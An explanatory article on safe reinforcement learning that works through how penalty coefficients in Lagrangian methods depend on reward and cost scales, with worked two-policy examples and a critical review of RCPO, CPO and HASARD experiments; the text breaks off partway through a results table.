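# Reward and cost scales in safe reinforcement learning: why one penalty setting does not fit every environment

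## How a penalty coefficient weighs rewards against costs

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step, the agent acts in an environment and receives a number called the reward, and the training algorithm changes the agent's behaviour so that it collects more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which counts whatever the designer wants to keep rare, such as collisions or falls. The aim is to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the cost under a limit.

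Most methods multiply the cost by a penalty coefficient, subtract the product from the reward and pass the difference to an ordinary learning algorithm. The coefficient sets how much reward the agent should give up to avoid one unit of cost, so a sensible value depends on how large rewards and costs are in the environment. Those sizes vary widely, even within one benchmark suite. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated point robot whose return was about 25 per episode and a simulated two-legged walker from the same suite whose return was in the thousands.

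### The constrained problem and its penalised form

A policy is the agent's rule for acting: for each state of the environment, it gives a probability to each available action. Run a policy for one episode (one attempt at the task, from start to end), add up the rewards, and average the total over many episodes. The result is the policy's reward return, J_R. The same sum over costs is its cost return, J_C. The designer sets a cost limit d, and a policy is feasible if its cost return is at or below d. The problem is to find the feasible policy with the highest reward return:

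maximise J_R subject to J_C ≤ d

A Markov decision process is an environment with states, actions, rewards and fixed probabilities of moving from one state to the next. Adding one or more costs with limits makes it a constrained Markov decision process. *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint* (Beutler and Ross, 1985) was motivated by computer and communication networks, where an operator wants the best long-run performance but must keep system crashes, for example, below an absolute limit.

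Their way of solving it is still the usual one. Replace the limit with a price λ, zero or greater, and maximise

J_R − λ(J_C − d)

This expression is the Lagrangian. λ is a Lagrange multiplier if training adjusts it according to how far the cost return is from its limit, and a fixed penalty coefficient if the designer sets it before training. For any given λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. This leaves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the reward at each step is the original reward minus λ times the cost. The method is attractive because any standard algorithm can then be used. But because λd drops out, the limit has no effect on training when λ is fixed, so the designer has to choose a λ that keeps the cost return within the limit.

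The penalty, λ times the cost, is subtracted from the reward, so λ has units of reward per unit of cost. If reward is metres travelled and cost is the number of collisions, λ is in metres per collision. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) calls the best multipliers "conversion factors" that merge several rewards into one. These multipliers therefore change when the units do.

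### Two policies and a limit of 25

Suppose an environment offers two policies. Policy A is cautious, with a reward return of 10 and a cost return of 0. Policy B is fast and careless, with a reward return of 100 and a cost return of 50. The cost limit is 25. A's penalised score is 10 + 25λ, and B's is 100 − 25λ.

| λ | Score of A | Score of B | Best policy | Its cost return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
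| 0 | 10 | 100 | B | 50 |
| 1 | 35 | 75 | B | 50 |
| 1.8 | 55 | 55 | tie | anything from 0 to 50 |
| 3 | 85 | 25 | A | 0 |

When λ is below 1.8, the learner ends up with B, at twice the permitted cost. When λ is above 1.8, it ends up with A and uses none of the cost allowance. Only λ = 1.8, where the two policies tie, can yield a cost strictly between 0 and 50. Beutler and Ross proved that, in general, neither the return nor the cost of the best penalised policy ever increases as λ rises. In this example, both fall in a single jump.

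The best feasible policy is an even mixture, which runs A or B with equal probability in each episode. The average cost return is then 25, which is at the limit, and the average reward return is 55. Half of all episodes still have a cost return of 50, because the limit applies only to the average. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (Jeong, Ko and Hong, 2026) makes the same point about mobile networks, where constraints on expected cost may permit violations on individual runs. The paper's energy budgets have to hold on every run, so at deployment its method blocks actions that would break a budget rather than relying on the penalty alone.

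Constrained problems often need mixtures. In the blog post's example, moving from the left state to the right one earns +1 of reward and −1 on a second score, which must average at least zero. Staying on the left earns nothing on either, and starting on the right earns +1 on both. Only the first step matters. If three starts in four are on the left, the post's formula gives a best policy that moves with probability one third. Always moving breaks the constraint, while never moving satisfies it but earns half as much as the best policy. Little randomness is needed, though. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that with M constraints, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a policy with no randomness. For long-run averages under a single constraint, randomness is unnecessary. *Randomized and past-dependent policies for Markov decision processes with multiple constraints*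 shows that a round-robin schedule is also optimal in that case, which here means alternating between A and B.

### The slope of the return–cost frontier

The value 1.8 is the optimal multiplier, λ*. At this value, the constrained problem's solution is among the best policies for the penalised problem. Geometrically, λ* is the slope of the return–cost frontier, the curve showing the highest reward return that any policy reaches at each cost return. For A and B, the frontier is a straight line from (0, 10) to (50, 100) in (cost return, reward return) coordinates, so its slope is 90/50 = 1.8.

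So λ* is the slope of the frontier at the limit, or the extra return from allowing one more unit of cost. If the limit rises from 25 to 26, the best mixture can include B in 52% of episodes, which raises the return from 55 to 56.8, a gain of 1.8. Spoor and colleagues interpret the slope as a measure of how restrictive a limit is, because a slightly tighter limit loses a lot of return where the frontier is steep and very little where it is flat.

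Real frontiers usually contain more than two policies, which can make the coefficient easier to choose. Suppose training can also produce a policy M with return 80 and cost 25. The frontier then has a corner exactly at the cost limit, with slope 2.8 to the left and 0.8 to the right, so M is the best policy for every coefficient between 0.8 and 2.8. A designer who guessed 1 or 2 would get the right answer. Because a fixed penalty can work even when its coefficient is a guess, success in one environment is weak evidence that the coefficient was well chosen.

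### Changing the units

Multiply every reward by a constant ρ. Each policy's J_R becomes ρJ_R, while costs and limit stay as they were. With a coefficient λ′ the penalised objective is now

ρJ_R − λ′(J_C − d) = ρ[J_R − (λ′/ρ)(J_C − d)]

If every reward is multiplied by a positive constant ρ, the penalized objective with a new coefficient λ′ is ρR − λ′C, where R is the original expected return and C is the expected cost. This equals ρ(R − (λ′/ρ)C). The positive factor ρ does not change which policy is best, so training has the same solutions as before only if λ′/ρ equals the old coefficient λ. The optimal coefficient λ* is therefore multiplied by ρ when the rewards are.

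Multiplying every cost and the limit d by κ changes the objective to J_R − λ′κ(J_C − d). The solution stays the same only if λ′κ equals the old λ, so λ* must be divided by κ. If rewards are also multiplied by ρ, the new value is λ*ρ/κ, so scaling rewards and costs by the same factor leaves λ* unchanged.

If the rewards in the example are multiplied by 10, A has return 100, B has return 1,000, and λ* rises to 900/50 = 18. A designer who keeps the old coefficient of 1.8 gets B, which incurs double the permitted cost. If the costs are multiplied by 10 instead (A costs 0, B costs 500, and the limit is 250), λ* falls to 0.18. The old 1.8 is now ten times too high, so training ends with A, whose return is 10 where 55 was available. The task is the same in both cases. Policy M's wide range of good coefficients does not help much either, because multiplying rewards by 10 moves that range from 0.8–2.8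 to 8–28, and the two ranges do not overlap. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) treats the relative numerical scale of reward and cost as a tuning problem in its own right.

Adding a constant to every return does not change λ*. If we add 1,000 to both returns, A has 1,010 and B has 1,100, but the slope is still 90/50 and λ* is still 1.8, because the slope uses the difference in return between policies, not the level of their returns. The typical size of the return is therefore a poor guide to the coefficient. At the even mixture, the ratio of return to cost was 55/25, or 2.2, before the addition and is 1,055/25, or 42.2, after it. A designer who set λ from the second ratio would overshoot λ* by a factor of more than twenty. The relevant size is the spread of returns across the policies worth considering, and a designer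 cannot measure it from a single trained agent.

### Episode length and discounting

A return is a sum over steps, so it depends on the episode length as well as the size of each step's reward or cost. Suppose episodes last 1,000 steps and both signals arrive evenly, with A giving a reward of 0.01 per step and B giving a reward of 0.1 and a cost of 0.05. Doubling the episode length doubles every return. B now has return 200 and cost 100, A has return 20 and cost 0, and λ* is 180/100, still 1.8. If the limit stays at 25, though, the agent can choose B in only a quarter of episodes if its average cost is to stay within the limit.

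Reward and cost often do not grow together as episodes get longer. If the agent receives a single reward for reaching a goal, doubling the episode length leaves the returns at 10 and 100 but still raises B's cost to 100, so λ* falls to 0.9. The rule about added constants assumes episodes of equal length. If the agent instead gets a bonus of 1 for every step it survives, and A lasts all 1,000 steps while B crashes after 900, A's return becomes 1,010 and B's becomes 1,000. A is then safer and has the higher return, so the constraint no longer binds and λ* is zero.

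Most algorithms also discount future rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives t steps ahead by γ^t, with γ a little below 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, discounted returns lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ) (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*). The upper limit is 100 for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999, so a small change in γ can act like a tenfold change in reward units.

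With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the returns of A and B in the evenly spread version of the example shrink to about 1 and 10, and B's cost shrinks to about 5. The slope is still 9/5, or 1.8, provided that the designer discounts both signals and restates the limit as 2.5. If the limit stays at 25, B appears to satisfy the constraint, which then has no effect on training, although B's undiscounted cost is still 50 per episode. If the algorithm discounts rewards but not costs, λ* is 9/50, or 0.18. If B's reward instead came as a single 100 at step 500, its discounted value would be about 0.66, which is less than A's return, so the agent would have no reason to prefer B even without a cost penalty.

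Multiplying a discounted return by 1 − γ turns it into a weighted average per step, which takes the horizon out of both the reward and cost sums. The blog post scales its whole Lagrangian this way, including the limits. The multiplier does not change, because rewards and costs shrink by the same factor.

### Zero duality gap

Penalising a cost and limiting it are different problems, but a theorem shows that they have the same optimal value when λ is chosen correctly. For each λ, let D(λ) be the highest penalised score that any policy reaches. D(λ) is never lower than the best feasible return, because a feasible policy's penalised score is its return plus λ times the gap between the limit and its cost. Every λ therefore gives an upper bound on the best feasible return. In the table, the bounds are 100, 75, 55 and 85. The lowest bound over all λ is 55, at λ = 1.8, and the even mixture's return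 is also 55.

The duality gap is the difference between the lowest bound and the best feasible return. Here it is zero, so using the right penalty coefficient loses no return compared with enforcing the limit directly. If the designer forbade mixtures, the best feasible policy would be A, with a return of 10. The lowest bound would still be 55, so the gap would be 45.

The return is not a concave function (roughly, a hill with one top) of the policy, and problems of that kind often have gaps. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that the gap is nevertheless zero if rewards are bounded and some policy satisfies the limit with room to spare, a requirement known as Slater's condition. They describe a policy by its occupation measure, the share of discounted time it spends on each combination of state and action. Returns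 and cost returns are both linear in these shares. For any weighted average of two policies' shares, there is a third policy with those shares, and its return and cost are the same weighted average of theirs. The frontier therefore never dips below a straight line between two of its points, and a curve of that shape has a penalty coefficient for every limit. Altman had already used linear programming to show that there is no gap under suitable conditions, in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, a paper first submitted in 1995.

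Two of the proof's assumptions matter in practice. The first is that the policy can be any possible policy, whereas a neural network can represent only some. Paternain and colleagues bound the resulting loss, and the bound grows in proportion to the network's approximation error, with a factor that includes the size of the multiplier. They tested this on a small grid world where an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. With exact optimisation the gap effectively vanished, and it widened as they made the policy's representation of the grid coarser. They concede that the usual network, which outputs the mean and perhaps the variance of an action, is in general not a universal approximator of distributions. The second assumption is that the transition probabilities are fixed. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement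 Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a counterexample in which a transition probability may lie anywhere between two bounds and the policy must hold up in the worst case. The gap is then positive, and it disappears when the two bounds are equal.

Even where the gap is zero, knowing λ* may not be enough to determine the policy. At λ = 1.8, A, B and every mixture of them score the same, so an ordinary algorithm may return any of them. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme example with three states. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and otherwise as much time as possible in a third. If both prices are below 1, the best penalised policy spends half its time in the third region, so it cannot meet both requirements. If one price is above 1 and higher than the other, the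 agent stays in that region permanently. If both are exactly 1, every policy ties, including those that badly violate the requirements.

Adjusting the multiplier during training partly solves this problem. Dual ascent raises λ when cost is above its limit and lowers it when cost is below, in proportion to the difference. The step size has its own units, so it must also change when the reward or cost scales do. Suppose the two-policy example starts at λ = 1.7 with a step size of 0.01. B is best at that value, and its cost is 25 over the limit, so λ rises to 1.95. Now A is best, and its cost is 25 under the limit, so λ falls back to 1.7. The agent keeps alternating between A and B, with an average cost of 25 and an average return of 55, as it should. But if only the last network is kept when training stops, the final policy is either A or B rather than a mix of the two.

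Calvo-Fullana and colleagues saw this switching in simulation, but the policy lagged behind the multiplier. In a run of 400,000 rollouts, the multiplier passed its threshold near rollout 382,000, but the policy switched only around rollout 390,000 because it first had to relearn its behaviour. To address this, they give λ to the policy as an extra input and keep updating λ after training, so that the deployed agent keeps switching. They add that when only one policy is best at λ*, the problem does not arise and ordinary dual ascent approaches the solution.

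### How large λ* can get

There is a standard upper bound on λ*, and its proof takes two lines. Take any strictly feasible policy, with return J_R′ and cost J_C′ < d. Its penalised score at λ* is J_R′ + λ*(d − J_C′), which cannot exceed D(λ*), and with zero duality gap D(λ*) is the best feasible return. Rearranging gives the form in which Ding and colleagues state it, here written for costs:

λ* ≤ (best feasible return − J_R′) / (d − J_C′)

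The numerator is the return lost by falling back on the safe policy, and the denominator is how far that policy's cost falls below the limit. With A as the safe policy, the bound is (55 − 10)/25 = 1.8, which is exact because A lies on the same straight segment of the frontier as the solution. If the only known safe policy had a return of −200 and a cost of 0, the bound would be 255/25 = 10.2, which is valid but too loose to be much help.

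The fraction's numerator scales with the rewards and its denominator with the costs. A task whose policies differ by thousands of points of return can therefore need a multiplier in the hundreds, while a task whose policies differ by 20 points can need one below 1. Any ceiling on λ has to allow for this range. If rewards are multiplied by 10, the required λ is 18, so with a ceiling of 10, training would settle on B and break the cost limit however long it ran.

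A tight limit can also make λ* large, since a limit close to the lowest achievable cost leaves every safe policy with little slack. Whether it does depends on the shape of the frontier. On the straight line between A and B, λ* is 1.8 at a limit of 25 and still 1.8 at a limit of 1. On a curve through the same two endpoints where return rises with the square root of cost, the slope, and therefore λ*, is about 1.3 at a limit of 25, 6.4 at a limit of 1 and 64 at a limit of 0.01. A coefficient tuned at one limit can thus be wrong by a factor of about fifty at another, even in the same environment with the same units of reward and cost.

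None of this lets a designer compute λ* in advance. The bound contains the best feasible return, which training is supposed to find. Substituting the ceiling of 1/(1 − γ) for the numerator gives a bound that always holds but is often far too high. With γ = 0.99 and a slack of 1, λ* could be anything up to 100. The slope itself depends on the transition probabilities, which the learner does not know at the start. Paternain and colleagues write that tuning such weights by hand "can be as hard as solving the RL problem itself".

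## Six simulated robots trained with the same fixed penalties

In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) trained six simulated robots with the same few fixed penalty coefficients. They concluded that a coefficient that gives satisfactory behaviour in one environment "may lead to catastrophic failure" in another. Their algorithm, RCPO, instead learns the coefficient during training. They offered two explanations for the failures, both concerning the size of the returns. This question of scale was taken up in later experiments.

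### The torque experiment

The robots are Swimmer, Walker2d, Hopper, Humanoid, HalfCheetah and Ant, standard models in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Each earns reward mainly by moving forward, and the agent controls it by setting the torque (turning force) of each motor. The cost at each step is the average torque across the motors, as a share of the maximum. Tessler and colleagues required the mean of this cost over an episode to be at most 25%. This limit applies to the average cost per step, but the penalty accumulates over the episode. In a full episode of 1,000 steps, a mean of 25% gives a cost return of 250.

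They trained each robot with λ fixed at 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100, using one million samples per run. The learning algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which restricts how far each update can move the policy. These are the results that matter most for the choice of coefficient:

| Robot | Fixed λ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0 | return of 2,989.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | return of −0.4, mean torque of 13.87% |
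| Ant | 0 | return of 1,313.1 |
| Ant | 0.1 | return of 1,012.2 |
| Walker2d | 0 | torque already within the limit |
| Humanoid | 100 | torque still above the limit |

Walker2d stays within the limit without a penalty, while Humanoid exceeds it even with a penalty a thousand times larger than the one that stopped HalfCheetah from running. A designer who tuned λ on one of these robots would have learned little about which value suits the others.

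### Does a higher return call for a larger penalty?

Tessler and colleagues first point to the level of the return. They argue that robots that reach high returns need a larger coefficient before they satisfy the limit, and that the same coefficient can produce a severely suboptimal policy on robots with low returns. They contrast Ant with Swimmer as an example. The argument would be exactly right if one robot's rewards were another's multiplied by ten, because λ* would then be ten times as large.

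HalfCheetah and Ant don't fit the expectation that a robot with a higher unpenalised return will withstand a given penalty better. HalfCheetah's unpenalised return is more than twice Ant's, yet at λ = 0.1 HalfCheetah lost its entire return, while Ant kept 77%.

Much of this contrast comes from how the two rewards are built. The Farama Foundation, which maintains the current versions of these environments, documents the formulas. According to the Farama Foundation's *Ant* page, the robot receives 1 point for every step on which it stays upright, so an ant that stands still for a full episode collects about 1,000. The Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* page lists no such bonus, and a motionless cheetah earns 0. (Both pages describe a later version than the one used in 2018, so they are a guide to the experiment rather than a record of it.)

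Without the 1,000 points for standing, Ant's return falls from about 313 to about 12, a loss of 96%. On this measure, both robots nearly stopped. Ant may have walked a little more than the 12 points suggest, since its reward also subtracts points for torque, but it could have earned most of the 1,012.2 by standing still. Adding a constant to every return doesn't change λ*, but here it makes a nearly total loss look mild.

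HalfCheetah's forward reward at each step is its speed in metres per second, and a step lasts 0.05 seconds, so a return of 2,989.5 means it ran at least 149 metres in a 50-second episode. With the penalty at 0.1, its return and mean torque imply that it moved roughly half a metre to four metres.

Return levels don't explain the results, even when the return from standing still is subtracted. HalfCheetah's return above standstill was almost ten times Ant's, so by that explanation a coefficient just large enough to stop Ant should have left HalfCheetah running.

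Walker2d is an exception for a different reason. Its unpenalised policy already meets the limit, so the constraint doesn't bind and λ* is zero, whatever the return. Whether the policy meets the limit depends on how much torque the best way of walking uses, which can't be inferred from the size of the return.

The torque penalties already built into the rewards don't predict the result either. Ant's reward subtracts 0.5 times the sum of the squared torques at each step, and HalfCheetah's subtracts 0.1 times that sum. Walker2d's weight is only 0.001, according to the Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* page, yet Walker2d was the robot that stayed within the limit without an added penalty. Because these rewards already penalise torque, "unpenalised" in this experiment means only that the designers added no further penalty.

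Return level cannot explain the size of Humanoid's failure at λ = 100. The Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* page lists a bonus of 5 per step, so a humanoid that stayed upright for a whole episode would collect 5,000 points from it. That is less than twice HalfCheetah's return, far short of a thousandfold difference.

A more likely cause is that Humanoid's episode ends when it falls. At λ = 100, a step with torque at 25% incurs a penalty of 25 points and earns about 5, plus a little for forward motion. Every such step lowers the penalised return, so the agent can gain by falling sooner. This reduces the total penalty but not the average torque per step, which is what the limit applies to. The best policy under this penalty would use almost no torque and so satisfy the limit. But the agent explores by adding random noise to its torques, and the same noise takes up a larger share of the range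 in Humanoid, whose motors have a range of ±0.4, than in the other robots, whose motors have a range of ±1. Until the agent learns to reduce the noise, it may find falling easier than keeping its torque near zero.

The six robots differ not only in their returns but also in their bodies, bonuses, built-in penalties and rules for ending an episode. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the coefficient has to differ between environments, but weak evidence that return level is the reason. Isolating the effect of return level requires rescaling the rewards of a single robot and changing nothing else, which Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel later did.

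### Penalties that arrive too early

The second explanation is that returns start low and grow as the robot learns, so a penalty that suits the end of training can outweigh the reward at the beginning. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the agent then responds only to the constraint and quickly settles in a local optimum.

This fits HalfCheetah better, because standing still is not the best policy at λ = 0.1. The cost is at most 1 per step, so the penalty can't exceed 0.1 per step, or 100 per episode. The policy that earned 2,989.5 without a penalty would still score at least 2,889.5 with one, but the policy that training produced scored about −14. Even if the running policy used full torque throughout, λ would have to exceed about 3 for standing still to be better. The same calculation applies to Ant, whose unpenalised policy would score at least 1,213 under the penalty, well above the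 1,012.2 that Ant ended with.

So running remained optimal, but training failed to reach it. One possible explanation is that a new agent, whose random torques produce no useful motion, can immediately increase its reward by using less torque. Running yields far more reward, but only after the agent has learned to coordinate six motors, and an agent that has already cut its torque has little chance of discovering how.

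Another possibility is that the penalty had a larger effect in the code than the formula suggests. If the training code divided rewards by their typical size before subtracting the penalty, a nominal coefficient of 0.1 could have acted like one of 10 or more. Without such scaling, it would be surprising if the penalty stopped HalfCheetah from running, because at half torque it adds only 0.05 per step to the 0.15 that the robot's reward already subtracts. *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Hu, Pei and colleagues, 2023) reports that the RCPO code was not distributed, so this explanation is hard to check.

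### How RCPO learns the coefficient

RCPO replaces the fixed coefficient with a Lagrange multiplier. Each round of training has five steps:

1. The agent acts in the environment, and the algorithm records the reward r and the cost c at every step.
2. The algorithm forms the penalised reward, r − λc, with the current λ.
3. A network called the critic learns to predict the discounted sum of future penalised rewards from each state.
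4. The policy changes so that actions that did better than the critic's prediction become more likely.
5. The algorithm compares the mean torque C with the limit d and adjusts the multiplier.

The adjustment is the basic form of dual ascent:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

Here η is the multiplier's step size, and the maximum keeps λ from falling below zero. The paper also allows a ceiling on λ.

RCPO needs only one critic because it combines reward and cost before passing them to the critic. A critic learns by relating the value of one state to the value of the next, which works for a discounted sum of per-step costs but not for every constraint a designer may want, such as an average over the whole episode. RCPO therefore uses the discounted sum to guide the policy and the real constraint to adjust λ. Lowering the discounted sum may not satisfy the real constraint, so the convergence proof has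 to assume that the two are compatible.

In theory, the critic learns fastest, the policy more slowly and λ slowest, so λ stays nearly constant while the policy adapts. Some learning algorithms reuse old experience. If they stored penalised rewards, the critic would learn from rewards penalised with a mixture of past values of λ. Tessler and colleagues therefore store rewards and costs separately and apply the current λ when the algorithm reads them back.

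"Reward Constrained Policy Optimization" proves that RCPO converges under these conditions to what it calls a near-optimal solution. The definition includes any policy that satisfies the constraint, however low its return, so a HalfCheetah that lies motionless would qualify. The theorem therefore guarantees that the limit is met, but not that the robot will walk.

The robot experiments also departed from the theory. The critic was meant to have a higher learning rate than the policy, but its nominal rate was lower, at 0.00015 compared with 0.0003. The proof also requires step sizes that shrink towards zero, but η was multiplied by 1 − 10⁻⁹ at each update, so it fell by only about 0.1% over a million updates.

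### RCPO's results on the six robots

Tessler and colleagues started λ at 0 and set η to 5 × 10⁻⁷ for all six robots. They report that RCPO satisfied the torque constraint on every robot, though they counted policies that were close to the limit as well as those below it. On most robots, RCPO also earned a higher return than the fixed coefficients that met the limit. On Hopper, they could not tell whether RCPO or a fixed λ of 0.1 was better.

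RCPO did worse than fixed coefficients on Walker2d. This is odd because the unpenalised policy already met the limit there, and RCPO is identical to unpenalised training as long as the multiplier λ stays at its initial value of zero. Either λ rose while torque was temporarily too high, or the difference was chance variation between runs. If λ did cause the worse result, Walker2d is a case where an adaptive penalty does harm during training even though the final solution needs no penalty.

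That account is hard to accept at face value because η is so small. If mean torque is 35%, which is 0.10 over the limit, each update raises λ by 5 × 10⁻⁸. At that rate, λ needs 200 updates to reach 0.00001 and two million to reach 0.1, and the run had fewer than two million samples. Even with an update after every sample and torque at its maximum throughout the run, λ could not have passed 0.375. On Walker2d, the per-step penalty at that value would be smaller than the reward for staying alive.

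A multiplier this small should have had little effect on robots with returns in the thousands, yet RCPO reduced their torque. This again suggests that the penalty had more weight in the code than in the published formula. The nominal values of λ are safer to compare within this experiment than with values from other papers.

### What "reward agnostic" covers

Tessler and colleagues describe RCPO as "reward agnostic", meaning that it doesn't depend on reward scale. This is true of the solution the algorithm is designed to find. Multiplying every reward by 10 doesn't change the best feasible policy, and dual ascent, unlike a fixed coefficient, can adjust to the larger λ*.

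The reward scale does affect how long λ takes to reach its solution, because the update to λ contains the cost, the limit and η, but not the reward. If the rewards grow tenfold, each update still raises λ by the same amount for the same excess torque, but λ must rise ten times as far. Until it does, the torque penalty is a tenth of its intended size, and the agent breaks the limit for longer. If training stops after a fixed number of samples, as it did here after one million, λ may never reach the required value.

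To reproduce the original path, the multiplier has to be ρ times its old value at every update when rewards are multiplied by ρ. This requires a step size of ρη. Changes in the cost have a stronger effect. If costs and the limit are multiplied by κ, the excess is κ times larger, while the multiplier needs to be κ times smaller, so the step size has to be η/κ². Changing both gives

η′ = ηρ/κ²

A designer could just as well write torque in percent, for example. The limit would then be 25 instead of 0.25, κ would be 100, and reproducing the original training would require a step size of 5 × 10⁻¹¹ instead of 5 × 10⁻⁷. If the designer kept the old step size, the multiplier would move 10,000 times too fast relative to its target and would probably swing between no penalty and a very large one.

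Starting λ at zero helps because zero is the same in all units. Any other starting value has to be rescaled along with the rewards. Even with η scaled correctly, training may differ, because larger rewards also produce larger critic errors and policy updates unless the learning algorithm normalises them.

RCPO removes the need to guess λ*, but the designer must still choose how fast λ approaches it, and the paper's own settings are evidence that this needs tuning. In a second environment, a rover crosses a grid and loses 0.01 points per step until it reaches its goal. Tessler and colleagues started λ at 0.6 there, to shorten the initial phase of training, and used a step size of 0.000025, fifty times the value for the robots. Losing 0.01 points per step can't bring the rover's discounted return below about −1, whereas the robots' returns run to thousands. If only the scale of the rewards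 mattered, the robots should have had the larger step size. The costs and the number of updates also differ, so a designer could not have derived one setting from the other by looking at the rewards.

### Later attempts to repeat the experiment

The 2023 ICLR blog post *Adaptive Reward Penalty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* reproduced the HalfCheetah task with another implementation of PPO, keeping almost all of the original settings and again training for a million steps. With the adaptive penalty, the robot walked forward and stayed within the torque limit.

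The fixed coefficients gave different results from the original ones. At λ = 1.0, ten times the value that had reduced the return to −0.4, the robot still earned about 1,500, with a mean torque of 39%. It stopped moving only when λ was 10 or 100. These results agree with the published formula, but the original result at 0.1 does not. At 39% torque, a coefficient of 1 subtracts 390 points per episode, so running remains worthwhile, whereas a coefficient of 10 subtracts 3,900, more than running earns.

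Because the bloggers needed larger multipliers, they had to raise λ's step size above the policy's learning rate. This breaks the assumption that λ changes slowest, though training still succeeded. They suggest that PPO's restriction on policy changes weakened the penalty. That can't be the whole reason, because the original experiment also used PPO. A difference in how the two programs scaled rewards or costs would explain both the larger coefficients and the larger step size.

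The code printed in the ICLR Blogposts reproduction updates λ using the mean cost minus a variable named after the multiplier, when it should subtract the cost limit. If the name is accurate, the limit doesn't affect the update, and the robot met it partly by luck. But the comment beside the code gives the correct formula, so the variable may just be badly named.

Hu and colleagues got a worse result with a wider set of robots. They trained Ant, HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Hopper and Swimmer with a looser torque limit of 40% and their own version of RCPO. This version replaced PPO with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that learns from stored experience, and met the limit only on Ant.

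RCPO may have missed the limit on HalfCheetah because its multiplier, λ, grew too slowly. Hu and colleagues started λ at 0.001, with a step size of 0.00001, and trained for a million steps. HalfCheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps, so the run had at most 1,000 episodes. If λ changed once per episode, it could not have exceeded 0.007, even with torque at its maximum throughout. Under the formula, that is far too small to restrain a robot that earns thousands of points. The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether RCPO would have met the limit with a larger step size or a longer run.

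The same paper compares fixed coefficients from 0.00001 to 100 and finds none that is good for every robot. Small coefficients tended to give high returns and too much torque, and large ones the reverse. This agrees with the 2018 conclusion, but the method makes the comparison harder to interpret. Hu and colleagues ran the sweep with an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of policies and selects among them by reward alone. The penalty affected only one learner, which trained largely on experience from policies selected without regard to torque. On HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper, torque under the large coefficients sometimes fell early in training and then rose again as returns improved. A larger coefficient could not correct this because it had no influence on which policies the population kept.

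## Whether a large enough fixed penalty works everywhere

Designers would not need to tune the penalty coefficient if some large value kept every agent within its cost limit and still let it learn its task. Two sweeps over fixed coefficients found no such value. In both, though, the penalty applied to all of the agent's cost, including the part that a limit would allow. In theory, the choice of coefficient should matter much less when the penalty applies only to cost above the limit, and two algorithms have used this kind of penalty with a single coefficient across several tasks.

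### Penalties of 1 and 5 in Ant-Circle

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced CPO, an algorithm that computes a new multiplier at every update, and compared it with fixed coefficients of 1, 5 and 50. In the paper's Ant-Circle task, a four-legged robot earns reward for running around a circle of radius 10. It incurs a cost of 1 for each step outside a 6-unit-wide strip through the circle's centre. About a fifth of the circle lies inside the strip, so a robot that follows the whole circle exceeds the cost limit of 10 many times over in a 500-step episode.

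Agents trained with a penalty coefficient of 1 maximised reward but incurred massive costs, while those trained with a coefficient of 5 kept costs low but never learned to earn any reward. If a good coefficient exists for this task, it probably lies between the two, where a search in powers of ten would have missed it.

The reward formula partly explains the abrupt change. A robot running along the circle at a speed of 1 earns 10 points per step. Achiam and colleagues increased the cost by the estimated probability of entering the unsafe area within the next 20 steps, so a step outside the strip can have a cost of up to 2. The penalty is then at most 2 points per step with a coefficient of 1, but it can reach 10 with a coefficient of 5, enough to cancel the reward.

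The formula does not explain why the agents earned nothing. A robot that circles the centre at a radius of 2 never leaves the strip and still earns about 0.2 points per step at the same speed, so standing still is not the best policy, whatever the coefficient. The robot loses at least 5 points for every step outside the strip, so it may learn to avoid the penalty before it learns to run, as HalfCheetah may have done in the torque experiment.

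### Four cost scales in six game tasks

Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025), in *HASARD*, ran a wider sweep on six tasks that use the engine of the video game Doom. The agent sees only the screen, from a first-person view. Depending on the task, it has to:

- deliver weapons without carrying too much weight (Armament Burden)
- collect items without standing on lava (Volcanic Venture)
- pick up health items and avoid harmful ones (Remedy Rush)
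- hit distant enemies and spare bystanders (Collateral Damage)
- climb down a cave without hard falls (Precipice Plunge)
- blow up barrels without hurting itself or others (Detonator's Dilemma)

Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO on the reward minus the cost, with the cost multiplied by a scale of 0.1, 0.5, 1 or 2. Each cell below gives the published reward return and then the cost return, on the easiest level. The cost limits are estimates based on the costs at which the benchmark's constrained methods settle. The best scale is the one with the highest reward whose cost is within the limit.

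| Task | Limit | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | Best scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | 50 | 16.40 / 9.09 | 3.86 / 1.64 | 0.13 / 0.10 | 0.00 / 0.04 | 0.1 |
| Volcanic Venture | 50 | 128.61 / 92.23 | 42.30 / 19.13 | 25.93 / 6.00 | 17.64 / 2.12 | 0.5 |
| Remedy Rush | 5 | 94.94 / 50.49 | 57.04 / 23.06 | 18.30 / 6.03 | 0.00 / 0.03 | 2, with no reward |
| Collateral Damage | 5 | 109.61 / 41.34 | 86.67 / 33.23 | 64.79 / 24.60 | 30.41 / 8.55 | none |
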